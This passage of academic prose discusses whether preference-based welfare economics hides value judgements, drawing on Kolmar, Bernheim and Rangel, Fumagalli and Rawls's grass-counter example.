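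Kolmar's charge is more convincing when a person's own attitudes conflict. Suppose a phone user sides with her plans on Sunday and with her urges on Tuesday. An economist who counts only Sunday's judgement needs a reason to do so. One possible reason is that sleep and work are good for her whatever she wants on Tuesday, which would be objectivist. Another is that she endorses her plans more often or more firmly. That reason would still depend on her attitudes, but the economist would have to explain why frequency or firmness should determine which judgement counts.

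Bernheim can avoid part of the charge because he and Rangel define welfare directly in terms of choice. But someone could still ask why we should care about welfare in that sense. If the answer is that people are entitled to run their own lives, that is still a value judgement, about how to treat people rather than what is good for them. The general complaint is older than Kolmar's paper. Fumagalli counts "dubious normative commitments" among the most influential objections to informed preference theories.

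The grass counter shows how an assumption about what people value can be used either as evidence or as a fixed standard. Rawls suspects a neurosis at first because hardly anyone wants to count grass for its own sake. That is a reasonable inference from what other people are like, and he is prepared to drop it if the man turns out to enjoy counting and nothing else. An observer who kept insisting that the man must really want friends, whatever he did or said, would be using the assumption as a fixed standard and no longer inferring the man's ends from anything about him.
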